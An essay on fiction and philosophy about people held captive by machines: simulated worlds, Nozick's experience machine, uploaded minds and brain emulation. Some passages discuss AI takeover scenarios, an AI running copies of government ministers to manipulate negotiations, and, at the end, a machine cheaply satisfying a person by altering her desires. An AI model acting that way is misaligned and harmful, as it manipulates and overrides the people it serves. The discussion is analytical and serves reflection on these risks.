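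Jim F. pointed out that Dan Simmons used a similar idea in *Hyperion* (1989) and *The Fall of Hyperion* (1990). In these novels, people live on many planets and travel between them through teleporting doorways called farcasters, which came largely from a community of AIs called the TechnoCore. The AIs borrow processing power from the brains of everyone who uses the network, without their knowledge or consent. People go on shopping and building houses with rooms on several worlds. They serve the AIs without being visibly captive, and Jim F. describes the arrangement as harmless.

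The harm comes from a faction of the AIs that finds human beings too unpredictable. Its solution is a parasite that slowly strips people of their minds and keeps their brains running as processors. If a machine needs only the brain, the argument from usefulness would give it a reason to preserve the tissue but also to get rid of the person, whose plans and objections are a nuisance.

Using human brains as processors makes much more engineering sense than using people as batteries. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and computers took decades to approach some of what it does, such as recognising objects in a cluttered room. But brains would make awkward components. A nerve cell fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a transistor can switch billions of times. The machine would have to raise a child for years before the brain was worth using, and it would need a way to send problems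 in and get answers out. It would also have to run the simulated world, which Plog thought might be there to keep the brains sane.

He also conceded that the AIs could do the processing themselves, and used people because people were available. This might explain why a machine would put an existing population to work, but not why it would breed a new one, as the machines in the film do. And if a machine wanted something that only a human mind could provide, copying a mind and making the upload work might take fewer resources than keeping people, since uploads don't need feeding.

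### How long people stay useful

Even if people are the most efficient source of something machines need, they have to remain so, and *R.U.R.* shows how quickly that can change. When its robots, which are made of artificial flesh, storm the factory, they spare only Alquist, who is in charge of building. Their leader, Radius, orders his death but changes his mind because Alquist works with his hands as a robot does, and the robots will need houses. Alquist asks them to kill him, but Radius tells him that he will work and serve robots.

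By the next act, the robots have made more goods than they can store, but when they try to make more robots, their machines turn out bloody lumps of flesh. The formula for artificial life has burned, and the robots have killed everyone who understood it. They beg Alquist to rediscover it. He protests that he doesn't know how, and they insist that he experiment on a living robot. He begins to cut one open but can't bear it and stops. An introduction to Paul Selver and Nigel Playfair's English version of *R.U.R.* says that the robots "saved the wrong man" and should have spared the company's physicist.

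Radius's mistake was to judge people by what the robots needed on the day they won. A more prudent machine might keep people as insurance against needs it couldn't yet foresee. This is probably the best argument from usefulness, but it only supports keeping some experts, and only while their knowledge exists nowhere else. If the formula had survived the fire, the robots could have read it and done without the physicist too.

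In Fred Saberhagen's Berserker stories, which began to appear in 1963, ancient war machines called berserkers have orders to destroy all life. They find some people useful as spies, saboteurs or subjects for study, and call them "goodlife". The orders apply to goodlife too, and each planet that these collaborators help destroy brings closer the time when the machines no longer need them. The most they can expect is to die later than everyone else, or less painfully.

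Marshall Brain's *Manna* describes a slower and more ordinary decline. Computers first replace middle managers, and for some years they direct the people who still clean and cook. Then robots take over the manual work too. The former workers end up in Terrafoam, welfare dormitories named after the cheap foamed clay that robots build them from.

Machines may need people for manual work longer than they need them for management. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1995), the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that people are superb at seeing and moving but poor at reasoning, so machines might match human thought before human dexterity. He still expected robots to surpass people in mind and body within about fifty years.

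The residents of Terrafoam survive after their labour becomes worthless because human beings still run the country and are prepared to house them, though not well. The narrator eventually moves to Australia, where robots also do all the work, and Marshall Brain compares life there to a luxury cruise that never ends. The Australians are no more useful to the robots than the people in Terrafoam, but they live better because everyone shares in what the robots produce, whereas in America a few rich owners take most of the benefit. In this novel, at least, people's usefulness doesn't determine whether they survive or how well they live.

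People might still be useful to a superintelligence that is better than them at everything, though not necessarily useful enough to be kept alive. According to the economic principle of comparative advantage, both sides can gain from trade, because time the superintelligence spends on small tasks is time lost from large ones. It might therefore leave some of the small tasks to people. But people need food, land and breathable air. Once a robot can do more with the same land and energy, a machine that aims only to maximize output would get more by using the robot instead.

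The argument from usefulness is strongest for a period when machines have taken control but still need people for physical work or for knowledge that only people have. A machine that killed everyone at that stage might soon lose its own electricity, because nobody would be left to repair the grid. But a machine that kept people alive would have a strong reason to shorten this period by making them work on their replacements.

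During those years people would have some power over the machine. When the robots threaten to kill Alquist, he tells them to go ahead, and they go back to pleading because they have nobody else to ask. A workforce that a machine couldn't yet replace could likewise refuse to work. But a machine with plenty of workers could punish some of them to frighten the rest, as Colossus does. Once robots can do everything, the machine loses nothing from a strike.

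Servitude is therefore unlikely to be permanent. Either people free themselves while the machine still depends on them, or it replaces them and has to decide what to do with them for other reasons. A machine that still farms people centuries after mastering fusion, as in *The Matrix*, must want something from them besides electricity.

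## People living in simulated worlds

Some people in simulated worlds have bodies elsewhere. Neo, the hero of *The Matrix*, lies in a pod with a cable in his skull, and a computer supplies everything he sees and touches. He can leave the simulation by waking up. Other characters exist only as part of the computation, so they have no body outside it to wake up in.

Whether a program could contain a person is disputed. In *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, Chalmers (2003) observes that minds would emerge inside a simulation only if the right computation is enough to produce a mind, a question that also arises for copied minds. If it is enough, he expects such simulations to be more common than those that need living bodies, which their makers would have to look after. In *Two New Doubts about Simulation Arguments*, Summers and Arvan (2021) argue that computation may not be enough. For example, if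 panpsychism is right that consciousness is a basic feature of matter, perhaps only brains in vats could live in a simulation.

### Three early versions

In Laurence Manning and Fletcher Pratt's "The City of the Living Dead" (1930), people lie motionless in a future city while machines wired to their nerves feed them adventures. They asked for the wires because the adventures were better than anything left for them to do.

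In Frederik Pohl's "The Tunnel Under the World" (1955), Guy Burckhardt wakes on 15 June from a nightmare about an explosion, in a town full of unusually aggressive advertising. After a night in his cellar, he discovers that the next day is also 15 June. The explosion was real and killed everyone in the town. An advertising business then copied the dead people's minds, without their consent, into tiny robots and put them in a tabletop model of the town. It tests campaigns on them by day and wipes their memories at night. The model is physical rather than computed, but Burckhardt's situation is much like that of someone living in a computer simulation.

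In Daniel F. Galouye's novel *Simulacron-3* (1964), scientists simulate a whole town inside a computer for market research, to reduce the need for opinion polls. Almost none of the town's conscious inhabitants know they are simulated. Douglas Hall, who takes over the project when its inventor dies, sees a colleague vanish and finds that nobody else remembers the man. He eventually works out that his own world is also a simulation, run by people in a world outside it.

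### The Matrix as a prison

Human businesses run the towns in Pohl and Galouye. In *The Matrix*, machines are in charge, and they keep the prisoners from waking because they supposedly need human bodies as a power source. Morpheus calls the Matrix "a prison for your mind". Neo believes he works for a software company in 1999, but the real date is closer to 2199.

Programs called agents guard this prison. An agent can take over the body of anyone still connected, so any passer-by may become one. The machines can also change the world while people are in it. They brick up the windows of a building to trap Morpheus's crew, and when Neo demands a phone call, Agent Smith seals his mouth. Most prisoners never notice, and Morpheus warns Neo that many depend on the system so completely that they would fight to protect it.

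Smith says that the machines first made the Matrix a perfect world where nobody suffered, but people would not accept it and "entire crops were lost". He thinks people kept trying to wake up because human beings define reality through misery, though others blamed the machines' inability to describe a perfect world in code. In *The Matrix Reloaded* (2003), the Architect, the program that designed the Matrix, adds that a second, grimmer version also failed. About 99 per cent of people accepted the simulation once it gave them a choice, even one they were barely conscious of. Those who refuse end up in an underground city called Zion, which the machines have already destroyed five times.

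The story helps us work out what machines that hold people captive in a simulation would care about. They want people to stay asleep, and they have a reason to make them happy only if that helps keep them asleep. The story is not evidence that real people would reject a perfect world.

Cypher, one of the freed prisoners, has spent nine years outside the Matrix, eating slop on a cold ship that the machines are hunting, and he wants to go back. Over dinner in a simulated restaurant, he tells Smith that he knows his steak doesn't exist, and that "ignorance is bliss". He offers to betray Morpheus if the machines will put him back as somebody rich and important, with no memory of leaving. He kills three crewmates before a fourth kills him.

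Cypher's murders make him easy to condemn, but they leave open whether his wish to go back would be wrong if he could do it without hurting anyone. The philosopher Robert Nozick had asked nearly that question 25 years earlier.

### Nozick's experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick imagined that "superduper neuropsychologists" could give people any experience they wanted, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. People would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains and believe the events were really happening. Everyone could plug in, so nobody would need to stay out to look after others.

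Nozick's target was hedonism about well-being, the theory that only pleasure and pain determine how well a life goes for the person living it. His argument has two steps that lead to an intermediate conclusion, and a third that turns it against the hedonist:

1. If pleasure is all that matters to people, they have no reason to turn down an option that offers more of it.
2. Plugging in would give them more pleasure than staying out.
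3. So if pleasure is all that matters to them, they have no reason to stay out.
4. But they do have a reason to stay out.
5. So pleasure is not all that matters to them.

The argument is valid, and Nozick made step 2 true by stipulation, so whether it succeeds depends on step 4. He gave three reasons to stay out of the machine. People want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, but someone floating in a tank is neither brave nor cowardly. Finally, the machine would confine them to a human-made world, out of contact with any deeper reality.

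If most people refused to plug into an experience machine, that would not prove that contact with reality is good for people, just as a widespread desire for wealth does not prove that everyone should want to be rich. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* therefore recommends reading the argument as an inference to the best explanation, in which the most likely reason most people refuse is that contact with reality is good for them. Experiments can test this version by checking whether something else explains the refusals.

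### Experiments on the choice

Most people refuse to plug into Nozick's experience machine. Dan Weijers found in 2014 that 84 per cent of his participants would not plug in, and Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that 71 per cent refused when given a shorter version of the story. But many people refuse for reasons that Nozick told them to ignore. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of Weijers's refusers rejected some part of the set-up, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. Philosophers in a study by Guido Löhr were no better at ignoring such reasons. One of them answered, "I cannot ignore my husband and son."

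Status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are, might also explain the refusals. To test this, De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, asked students to imagine that they were already in the machine. In his story, a man turns up one Saturday morning and apologises for a mistake: the machine was meant for somebody else. He offers to return the student to real life. If the student prefers to stay, he will erase the memory of the conversation, a detail quoted in *A Response to Experience Machine* (2022). The Chronicle of Higher Education reported how many chose to leave:

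| What the students were told about their real life | Chose to leave the machine |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| They were in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| They were multimillionaire artists in Monaco | 50% |

De Brigard concluded that people value the life they are used to, even if it is virtual. He defended the same view in a later chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), and added risk aversion as another possible influence.

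The evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest, because each group had only 24 students, according to *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018), the slides of a workshop talk. The difference between 54 and 50 per cent is a single student, and a much larger group might have given anything from about a third to three quarters. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 13 per cent as the result for the reversed question in general, but that figure came only from students who were told they would wake up in prison. About half of those who were told nothing about their real life were willing to give up everything familiar to reach it, which is hard to explain if people care only about the status quo.

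Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objects that reversing the question makes the machine the status quo, so the bias then favours staying in. Weijers's 2014 study avoided this problem with a story about a stranger, Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and has enjoyed the machine half far more. Asked what would be best for Boris, 54.5 per cent of 82 people chose the machine, whereas 16 per cent of another 79 would have plugged into Nozick's machine. In his later slides, Weijers attributes 12 points of this roughly 40-point shift to neutralising the status quo, 12 to choosing on a stranger's behalf and 16 to removing irrelevant details, so by his figures status quo bias accounts for less than a third of it.

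Boris has much more fun in the machine, so someone could choose the machine for him and still think that reality matters. Rowland therefore gave 81 people a version in which both lives were equally happy, and 73 of them chose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticizes him for not letting people answer that the two lives were equally good. But he had asked them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. A more serious criticism is that anyone who suspects even slightly that reality matters will choose it when both lives are equally happy, so the survey can't show how much pleasure people would give up for it.

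People may also be attached to particular other people more than to reality in general. Weijers asked 140 American adults whether they should accept a permanent place in a machine where they would meet only simulated versions of their favourite people, and 42 per cent thought they should. He asked another 101 to suppose that their family and friends had all entered machines of their own, so that they would never meet again either way, and 68 per cent thought they should accept. The results come from slides, not a published paper, but the 26-point gap is too large to ignore.

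Acceptance also depends on the technology. It rose from 29 to 53 per cent when Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill that improves people's feelings without changing their perception of the world. That might be because people don't want to lose their perception of the real world, or just because pills are more familiar than tanks. Kelly Inglis asked about a future in which every sentient being receives constant pleasure from a machine, without a simulated world, and only 5.3 per cent of her participants thought it was a good one.

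Status quo bias can't explain Cypher's choice. His real life is about as grim as the prison in De Brigard's story, but he has lived it for nine years, so the bias should keep him on the ship. He also has to trust his jailers with only Smith's word to go on, whereas in Nozick's 1989 revision of his thought experiment, "friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy" provide the machines. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against using the film to understand Nozick for a similar reason, since viewers who reject the Matrix may be objecting to enslavement.

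Cypher might not even survive the transfer. The philosopher Christopher Belshaw points out that an unremarkable person who suddenly seemed to rival Proust would find it odd, so a machine would have to change them a great deal to make the experience convincing. The person enjoying it might then not be the one who signed up. The encyclopedia treats this worry as breaking the rules of the thought experiment, because Nozick's story implies that the customer survives. Nozick can stipulate that, but someone who asks real machines to erase his memory and make him famous has no such guarantee.

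### Can a simulated world be real?

Cypher and Nozick both assume that what happens in the machine isn't real. Chalmers, a philosopher at New York University, thinks this is wrong about people who have always lived in a simulation. He starts from the claim that physical processes consist of computation at some level beneath the smallest particles, that beings outside physical space and time created the physical world, and that people's minds lie outside that world but interact with it.

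Any of these claims may be false, but tables would still exist if they were true. If physicists found that electrons consisted of bits, there would still be electrons. People who believe that a god created the world don't doubt that they have hands, and neither do people who agree with Descartes that minds are not physical.

Chalmers then adds that the creators designed the computation as a simulation of a world, and argues that this is exactly the situation of someone who has always lived in a matrix. Such a person has a mind outside the simulated space, connected to a computation that somebody made. If tables and hands still exist under the three-part claim, they must also exist for someone in a matrix. At the start of the film, Neo is therefore right to think that he has hair, even though his body in the pod is bald. He uses "hair" to mean the stuff he has always called hair, which is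 made of bits.

Chalmers argues that any computation detailed enough to simulate physics could also be what physics consists of, no matter who built it or why. This is his reply to the objection that a simulation of something isn't the thing itself. But the computation has to cause someone's experiences in the right way, so a simulated city with nobody connected to it would be only a simulation.

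This is a good argument about hair and tables, but it requires people to have lived in the simulation long enough for their words to refer to the things in it. Many of the stories don't meet that condition. Chalmers accepts that someone who entered yesterday, and thinks she is in a Las Vegas casino when she is in a laboratory, is mistaken. So is anyone who enters Nozick's machine from ordinary life. Cypher's case is stranger because he grew up in the Matrix. If Smith kept his promise, Cypher's beliefs about his steak would be true, but his beliefs about his career would be false.

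The simulation also has to cover the whole world. In *The Truman Show* (1998), Truman sits at real tables, but actors play everyone he knows and his town is a set. Chalmers thinks this would be worse to discover than the Matrix, because many more of Truman's beliefs are false. People who learned that their world was made of bits could get used to it, but they might go insane if they learned that they were in Truman's position.

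Chalmers returned to the subject in his book *Reality+* (2022), which also covers virtual worlds that people might build and enter by choice. Nautilus' *The Simulated World According to David Chalmers* describes him as believing that life in a simulation is still perfectly meaningful. He also distinguishes virtual worlds from Nozick's machine, which runs a script, because people in a virtual world can make their own decisions and meet one another.

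Even if a simulated world is real, it is still wrong to deceive people or hold them captive in it. Chalmers admits that a matrix's creators might interfere in it, leaving its inhabitants with much less control than they think they have. He answers that a meddling god could do the same in an unsimulated world. This reply defends the reality of the simulated world, but it doesn't excuse the interference. Neo's beliefs about the objects in his apartment could all be true, and the machines would still have bred him in captivity and hidden it from him. If Sparrow is right that freedom means having no master, Neo would be unfree even if the machines never interfered.

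### Falsehood, isolation, manipulation and confinement

People in simulated worlds may suffer from false beliefs, loss of contact with others, manipulation, or being unable to leave. The stories are easier to judge when these faults are considered separately, since a world can have one without the others.

Pohl's story is the clearest case of false belief, since Burckhardt is wrong about the date, the size of his town and whether he is alive. But some false beliefs do more harm than others. The philosopher Shelly Kagan imagined a businessman who is happy because he thinks his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, when they are all deceiving him for their own gain. He is right about his physical surroundings, but his life seems much worse than it feels because he is wrong about people, as Truman is.

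In the Matrix, by contrast, nearly everyone Neo meets is another prisoner, so two people there can have a real friendship. The wired sleepers in Manning and Pratt's city have lost such friendships, since each has adventures alone while lying among thousands of others. If Weijers's respondents are typical, that loss is much of what people dislike about the experience machine, and a shared simulation would avoid it.

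Galouye's novel best illustrates manipulation. The operators built the town to test people's reactions, and they can delete a man along with everyone else's memory of him. Hall's operator can go on tormenting him even after he learns the truth. Pohl's advertisers also manipulate people, but they rely on their subjects' ignorance. If a simulation's makers started it and then left it alone, nobody would be manipulating its inhabitants, and they would be no more at anyone's mercy from day to day than people on Earth are.

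A way out would limit all of these harms, provided that people knew about it. The psychologist Joshua Greene imagined a company that interrupts its customers' simulated lives every ten years, tells them the truth, and asks whether they want to continue. Those who say yes forget the interruption. They are deceived for nearly all their lives, but they aren't prisoners, and even if all of humanity entered the machines, people could still change their minds at the next interruption. The barely conscious choice that the Architect describes is a poor substitute, because the people in the Matrix don't know they can leave. They depend on a few rebels to free them, and the machines keep destroying the rebels' city.

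To leave a simulation, a person also needs a body outside it. Neo has one, but it is so weak from disuse that Morpheus's crew has to rebuild his muscles, and his eyes hurt because he has never used them. Hall, who has no body outside his simulation, gets out only because a woman from the world outside helps him take over the body of the man who runs it.

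## Uploaded and copied minds

Like Hall, an upload has no body of its own to wake up in. Whoever runs its computer can copy it, pause it, reset it, speed it up and own it like any other file. Even the worst-treated human prisoner is protected from some of this, because he can be in only one cell at a time, a year in that cell takes a year, and no warder can return him to the day he arrived.

### A thousand years a minute

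In the *Black Mirror* episode "White Christmas" (2014), a woman called Greta pays for a copy of her mind to run her house and make her toast the way she likes it. The copy, kept in an egg-shaped device called a cookie, wakes up believing that she is Greta and refuses to work. Matt, the technician, coerces her without physical pain by making six months pass for her in a few seconds, with nothing to do. After that, she is desperate for a job. Solitary confinement normally takes up the jailer's time too, but Matt hardly has to wait.

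Later the police extract a confession from a copy of a murder suspect, Joe Potter. An officer then sets the copy to experience 1,000 years a minute, with a Christmas song on repeat. At that rate the copy experiences 60,000 years in an hour and 1.44 million years in a day, which is nearly five times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed.

The copy would be running about 526 million times as fast as a living brain, which is almost certainly too fast for any real computer. A signal that might take ten milliseconds to cross a living brain would have to cross the copy in 19 picoseconds, and light travels less than 6 millimetres in that time. The amount of computing required is just as great an obstacle. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes between 300,000 and 4 million operations a second. If human neurons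 took no more, Joe's sentence would need between 14 million and 180 million machines that each perform a billion billion operations a second, which is roughly what the fastest supercomputers can do.

The cruelty doesn't depend on the exact figure, though, because even a copy running only a thousand times too fast would live through most of a year overnight.

### Waking up as the copy

Greg Egan assumed the opposite in his novel *Permutation City* (1994). His uploads, called Copies, live at least seventeen times more slowly than people, and those who can't afford much computer time live more slowly still. Early in the book Paul Durham wakes up, realises he is a Copy, and looks for the command that lets a Copy shut itself down. The living Durham has disabled it because his earlier Copies had all used it.

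The Copy remembers planning the experiment. He agreed to it, in a sense, but as the man who expected to stay outside. He also knows that pleading with that man will do little good.

The living Durham then has the computer calculate the Copy's mental states at longer and longer intervals, and later out of order, while the Copy counts aloud to ten. The Copy notices nothing. If Egan is right, an upload could never tell from the inside that somebody had paused it, even for a century.

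Durham goes much further. He reasons that if the timing and order of the calculations make no difference to the experience, perhaps the computer makes no difference either, and any scattered events that happen to fit the pattern would be enough. He sells rich Copies a place in a universe that is supposed to carry on after its computer stops. A reader can accept the experiment's result but reject this conclusion, because the experiment still involved calculating every state the Copy experienced. If Durham were right, switching off a captive upload would not end its suffering.

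### One worker, many times over

"Lena" (2021), a short story by the pseudonymous writer qntm, is written as an encyclopaedia article about a computer file. The file is a brain scan of Miguel Acevedo, a neurology graduate who volunteers in 2031 and becomes the first person whose scan runs properly. At first he controls who may have copies, but unauthorised copies spread, and American courts rule that he has no right to decide how others use his brain image. Operators use the copies for tasks such as driving vehicles and running warehouse drones.

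Every copy of Acevedo starts from the same moment in 2031, cheerful and curious about the research. Operators have found by trial and error that a copy works best if they tell him it is 2033 and that the original Acevedo is alive and well. They can use the same lie indefinitely, because each copy hears it for the first time. Unlike human prisoners, who learn their captors' tricks and warn one another, Acevedo keeps nothing he learns from one run to the next, while the operators keep getting better at using him.

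According to the article, his copies have lived more than 152 billion years in total, about as many as the world's present population lives in nineteen years. This falls short of an s-risk, but it suggests how a story about a single prisoner could approach that scale. Unlike AM, an owner of uploads can make more prisoners as long as there are computers to run them.

A weak point in the plot is that operators talk each new upload into cooperating when they could save one cooperative copy and reuse it. TophWells, a commenter in the online discussion *Lena by qntm (2021)*, finds this odd but thinks it doesn't matter, because the story is a parable about slavery and labour rights. Mercator (2023), in *A Literary Analysis of “Lena” from an AI Perspective*, likewise describes the story's original theme as dehumanisation and automation. This reading is probably right. But reusing a cooperative copy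 would make the upload's situation worse, because the owner would then have a worker who had already given in.

### A private collection

In the *Black Mirror* episode "USS Callister" (2017), Robert Daly, a programmer who feels that his colleagues don't respect him, copies them into a private version of the online game he helped to create. He makes the copies play the adoring crew of his spaceship. He turns some of them into monsters, and when the copy of Nanette Cole, a new employee, defies him, he removes her face.

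Daly also copies a crew member's young son and throws the boy out of an airlock. Because Daly keeps the boy's DNA, he can bring him back and kill him again, so unlike an ordinary kidnapper, he can still use his hostage as a threat after killing him.

Recreating Nanette's memories from her DNA is the least believable part of the story. Identical twins share nearly all their DNA but not their memories, so Daly could at best grow someone who looked like Nanette. To get her memories, he would have to scan her brain.

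The crew escape because Nanette's copy blackmails the living Nanette into helping. In the 2025 sequel, "USS Callister: Into Infinity", they are loose in the public game, where they must rob players for the currency they need to move about. They are free of Daly but still live on a company's computers. At the centre of the game they find another copy of Daly, who is confined there and whose work explains why the game is so good. He insists he is a good guy, then tries to copy Nanette against her will to keep him company.

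*Trapped in the machine*, an essay comparing these episodes with Ellison's story, concludes that people and machines alike will do horrific things if nobody can stop them. The sequel only weakly supports this, since its second tyrant is a copy of the first. But the two episodes do show how little a person would need to do such things. Daly needs no followers, and hardly anyone outside knows he has prisoners.

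### San Junipero

The hopeful case, "San Junipero" (2016), comes from the same series. Old and dying people visit a simulated seaside town for a few hours a week, and can move there permanently when they die. Yorkie, who has been paralysed since she was 21, is eager to move. Kelly plans to refuse, because her husband chose not to go and their daughter died before the town existed. She eventually changes her mind and joins Yorkie.

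This version of uploading avoids nearly every problem in the other stories. The residents try the town before they choose it, they know where they are, and they have one another. Nobody keeps them there, and they can end their lives in the town whenever they like. Some are still bored enough to seek out any sensation they can find.

The last scenes show that a company owns the machines that store them. It could do to Yorkie everything Matt does to Greta's copy, and nothing in the episode suggests she could prevent it. On Sparrow's view, she therefore has a master. Many people in her position would still accept this, given what her life outside was like, but a bankruptcy or change of owner would matter far more to her than it does to most customers.

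### When the owner is an AI

The captors in these stories are people, companies and the police. An AI would have different motives. It would be unlikely to want uploads for their labour, because if it could run a human mind, it could probably run software that did the same work without one. It also might not share the officer's spite. Joe's copy has already confessed, so punishing it achieves nothing, and a machine with no desire for revenge would have no reason to do it.

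An advanced AI might still want uploads to find out what people will do, a purpose that only human minds can serve. An AI negotiating with a government could run copies of the ministers and try one argument after another on them, much as Acevedo's operators do with him. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the term "mind crime" for the harm a machine might do to conscious minds that it simulated within itself, and gave such research as an example.

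An AI might also upload people out of kindness. Greenblatt estimates that uploads would need far fewer resources than living people, so an AI that cared about people only slightly might scan them all without asking and consider them saved.

The larger difference is how captivity ends. Daly dies, and his crew go free. Nanette's copy can blackmail someone outside the simulation, and Acevedo can go to court, though he loses. An AI that had taken over the world would not grow old, and nobody outside its control would have the power to intervene. A cruel human owner commits a crime, perhaps an enormous one, but an AI owner with no rivals could make the same treatment permanent for everyone, which would be an existential catastrophe.

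### Can anyone wrong an upload?

Matt tells Greta's copy that she is code. Anyone who thinks he wronged the copy has to believe that she was conscious, could suffer, and was a different person from the Greta who paid for her.

The main objection to the first claim is that simulating a thing doesn't produce it. The philosopher John Searle pointed out that a simulated fire burns nothing down, and argued that a simulated brain need not have a mind either. Chalmers replies with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to signals in the same way, so she keeps behaving normally. If her consciousness faded along the way, she would still be rational but would sincerely describe vivid experiences she no longer had, which Chalmers finds hard to believe.

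This is a strong reply if the copy reproduces what each neuron does, but a much weaker one if the program only talks like the original. Zanichelli and colleagues call the first kind of copy an emulation, which works by the same internal causes as the brain, and the second a simulation, which only has to match the brain's outputs. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It could imitate the writer's style, but would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out. Such a program's pleading would prove very little, even if it were as moving as that of Greta's copy.

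Even the stronger reply doesn't settle the matter, because some theories hold that consciousness depends on the physical structure of the hardware as well as the pattern of signals. But this doubt shouldn't reassure an owner much, since even a 10 per cent chance that Acevedo's copies were conscious would mean an expected 15 billion years of forced labour.

Matt makes the copy give in through boredom and loneliness, which need no injury. This challenges the view that uploads might be conscious but can't suffer, because pain and fear depend on a body, with its hormones and racing heart. If six empty months make the copy give in, then whatever makes empty months unbearable for a human being must be at work in her too. It might be at work without being felt, but to say so is to doubt again that she is conscious, which this view had granted.

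An owner might be able to turn off an uploaded mind's suffering, just as the residents of San Junipero can set their own pain to zero. But in *Reality+*, Chalmers argues that a conscious being with no pleasure or pain would still matter morally. If he is right, it could be wrong to own or delete such a being.

One objection to the third claim is that the copy is Greta, who may do as she likes with herself. This might be true at the instant of copying. A moment later, one is recovering from surgery and the other has no body. From then on neither feels what happens to the other, so Greta can eat her breakfast without feeling anything the copy went through to make it. Her earlier consent doesn't support the objection either, because people agree to such things assuming they will be the one outside, as Durham's Copy shows.

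Resetting makes the counting harder. It is disputed whether running the same scan twice with exactly the same inputs would produce two sets of experiences or only one. Bostrom has argued for two. The problem mostly doesn't arise for Acevedo's copies, because they do different jobs. It is also unclear what a copy loses when the operator deletes it at the end of its shift. The economist Robin Hanson suggests in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a society of uploads, that short-lived copies might regard this as no worse than forgetting part of a day. That could be reasonable for someone whose other copies remember her and share her plans, but Acevedo's copies have only a scan from 2031 to go back to.

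### How far brain emulation has come

Nobody has uploaded any animal. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fruit fly walking, grooming itself and eating, and its chief executive announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* explains that Eon had connected a simple computer model of the 139,255 neurons in a fly's brain to a virtual fly body. Other scientists had already published both, along with a connectome, or wiring diagram, of the brain. When the virtual leg touches sugar, for example, the program activates taste neurons, runs the brain model for 15 milliseconds, reads the activity of a few neurons that Eon's engineers picked by hand, and turns it into a command such as "feed" or "turn left".

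The body already contained programs for walking and grooming, so the brain model only had to choose among them. A short list of rules (if dusty, groom; if there is sugar, feed) would have produced much the same video. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) itself describes the fly as "very much a work-in-progress". Kenneth Hayworth of the Brain Preservation Foundation, who advises the company, says he had told it not to claim an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*

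About two weeks later, another group used a small trained network to connect a model of a nematode worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body. The fly walked convincingly, although the worm has 302 neurons and no legs, which showed that a lifelike walk proves little. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* presents the combination as a warning about such methods.

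*Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an overview in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, traces the 91 per cent figure that often appeared in reports about Eon. The brain model's makers could test 164 of its predictions, and 91 per cent of those were correct, but they concerned only feeding and antenna cleaning. A connectome records how many contacts two neurons share, but not how strong each contact is, how learning changes it, or how chemicals such as dopamine make the same circuit behave differently. By mid-October 2026 Eon had published no peer-reviewed paper on the combined system.

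Eon's chief executive told his critics that uploading comes in levels. But if any model built on a wiring diagram counts as a partial upload, scientists had achieved one before Eon started. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* offers a better test, whether the copy carries a particular animal's memories. Eon's fly fails this test, and so would a human copy that behaved like people in general. Greta's copy is useful only because she knows Greta's own preferences, such as how she likes her toast.

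The wiring diagrams have improved. In September 2026, Google Research and the Janelia research campus published a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date. It covers about 166,700 neurons and includes the nerve cord, which controls the legs and was missing from Eon's model. A human brain has around 86 billion neurons, more than 500,000 times as many.

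The largest piece of human brain mapped in comparable detail is a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the whole, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. It contains about 16,000 cells, and people have fully checked the tracing of 104 of them. Mapping costs have fallen from an estimated $16,500 a neuron for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 a neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and the images would fill at least 2 zettabytes (2 billion terabytes). To check that an emulation behaves like the original, researchers would also need to record the activity of more than 90 per cent of the individual neurons in a brain at the same time, which no one has done in any animal.

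Programmers began playing with the new fly map within days. Leong (2026) reports in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* that Alex Wormuth connected it to the video game *Doom* and made the program stimulate two dopamine cells as a punishment whenever the player took damage. Some people who saw such demonstrations worried that the programmers were torturing a fly. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, says flatly that virtual fly brains are not conscious. He is very likely right about these models, which leave out most of what makes the dopamine cells matter to a living fly. There is no agreed test for when a better model would deserve more caution, and Zanichelli and colleagues leave consciousness out of their report.

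Some people already hope to be copied, long before the technology exists. The American company Nectome is developing a way to fix a brain chemically and store it cold, in case somebody can one day reconstruct the mind from the brain's structure. In 2015 researchers showed that the method preserved the brains of rabbits and pigs in fine detail, but it can't restore any activity, as Ámbito's *¿Es posible transferir la mente humana a una computadora para siempre?* points out. If reconstruction ever worked, the customers would wake up on a computer belonging to someone they had never met, and the original people would no longer be alive to sue, as Acevedo was.

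## People altered so that they are content

Whoever runs an upload could edit her desires as easily as her surroundings, and an AI with good enough drugs or surgery could do much the same to a living person. This changes what people want, whereas the experience machine changes only what they seem to have, so an altered person may see her situation clearly and like it.

### The cheaper way to satisfy people

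Suppose satisfaction is the fit between what people want and what they have. If a woman has four rooms and wants ten, a machine told to make her satisfied can build six more or make her want only four. Its instructions don't favour either method, so it will choose the one that takes fewer resources.

The numbers here are invented. Land is running short, so the first extra room takes 10 units of resources, the second 20, and so on up to 60 for the sixth. Changing the woman's mind takes 25 units for every room she stops wanting.

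| What the machine does | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Builds six rooms | 210 |
| Makes her want six fewer rooms | 150 |
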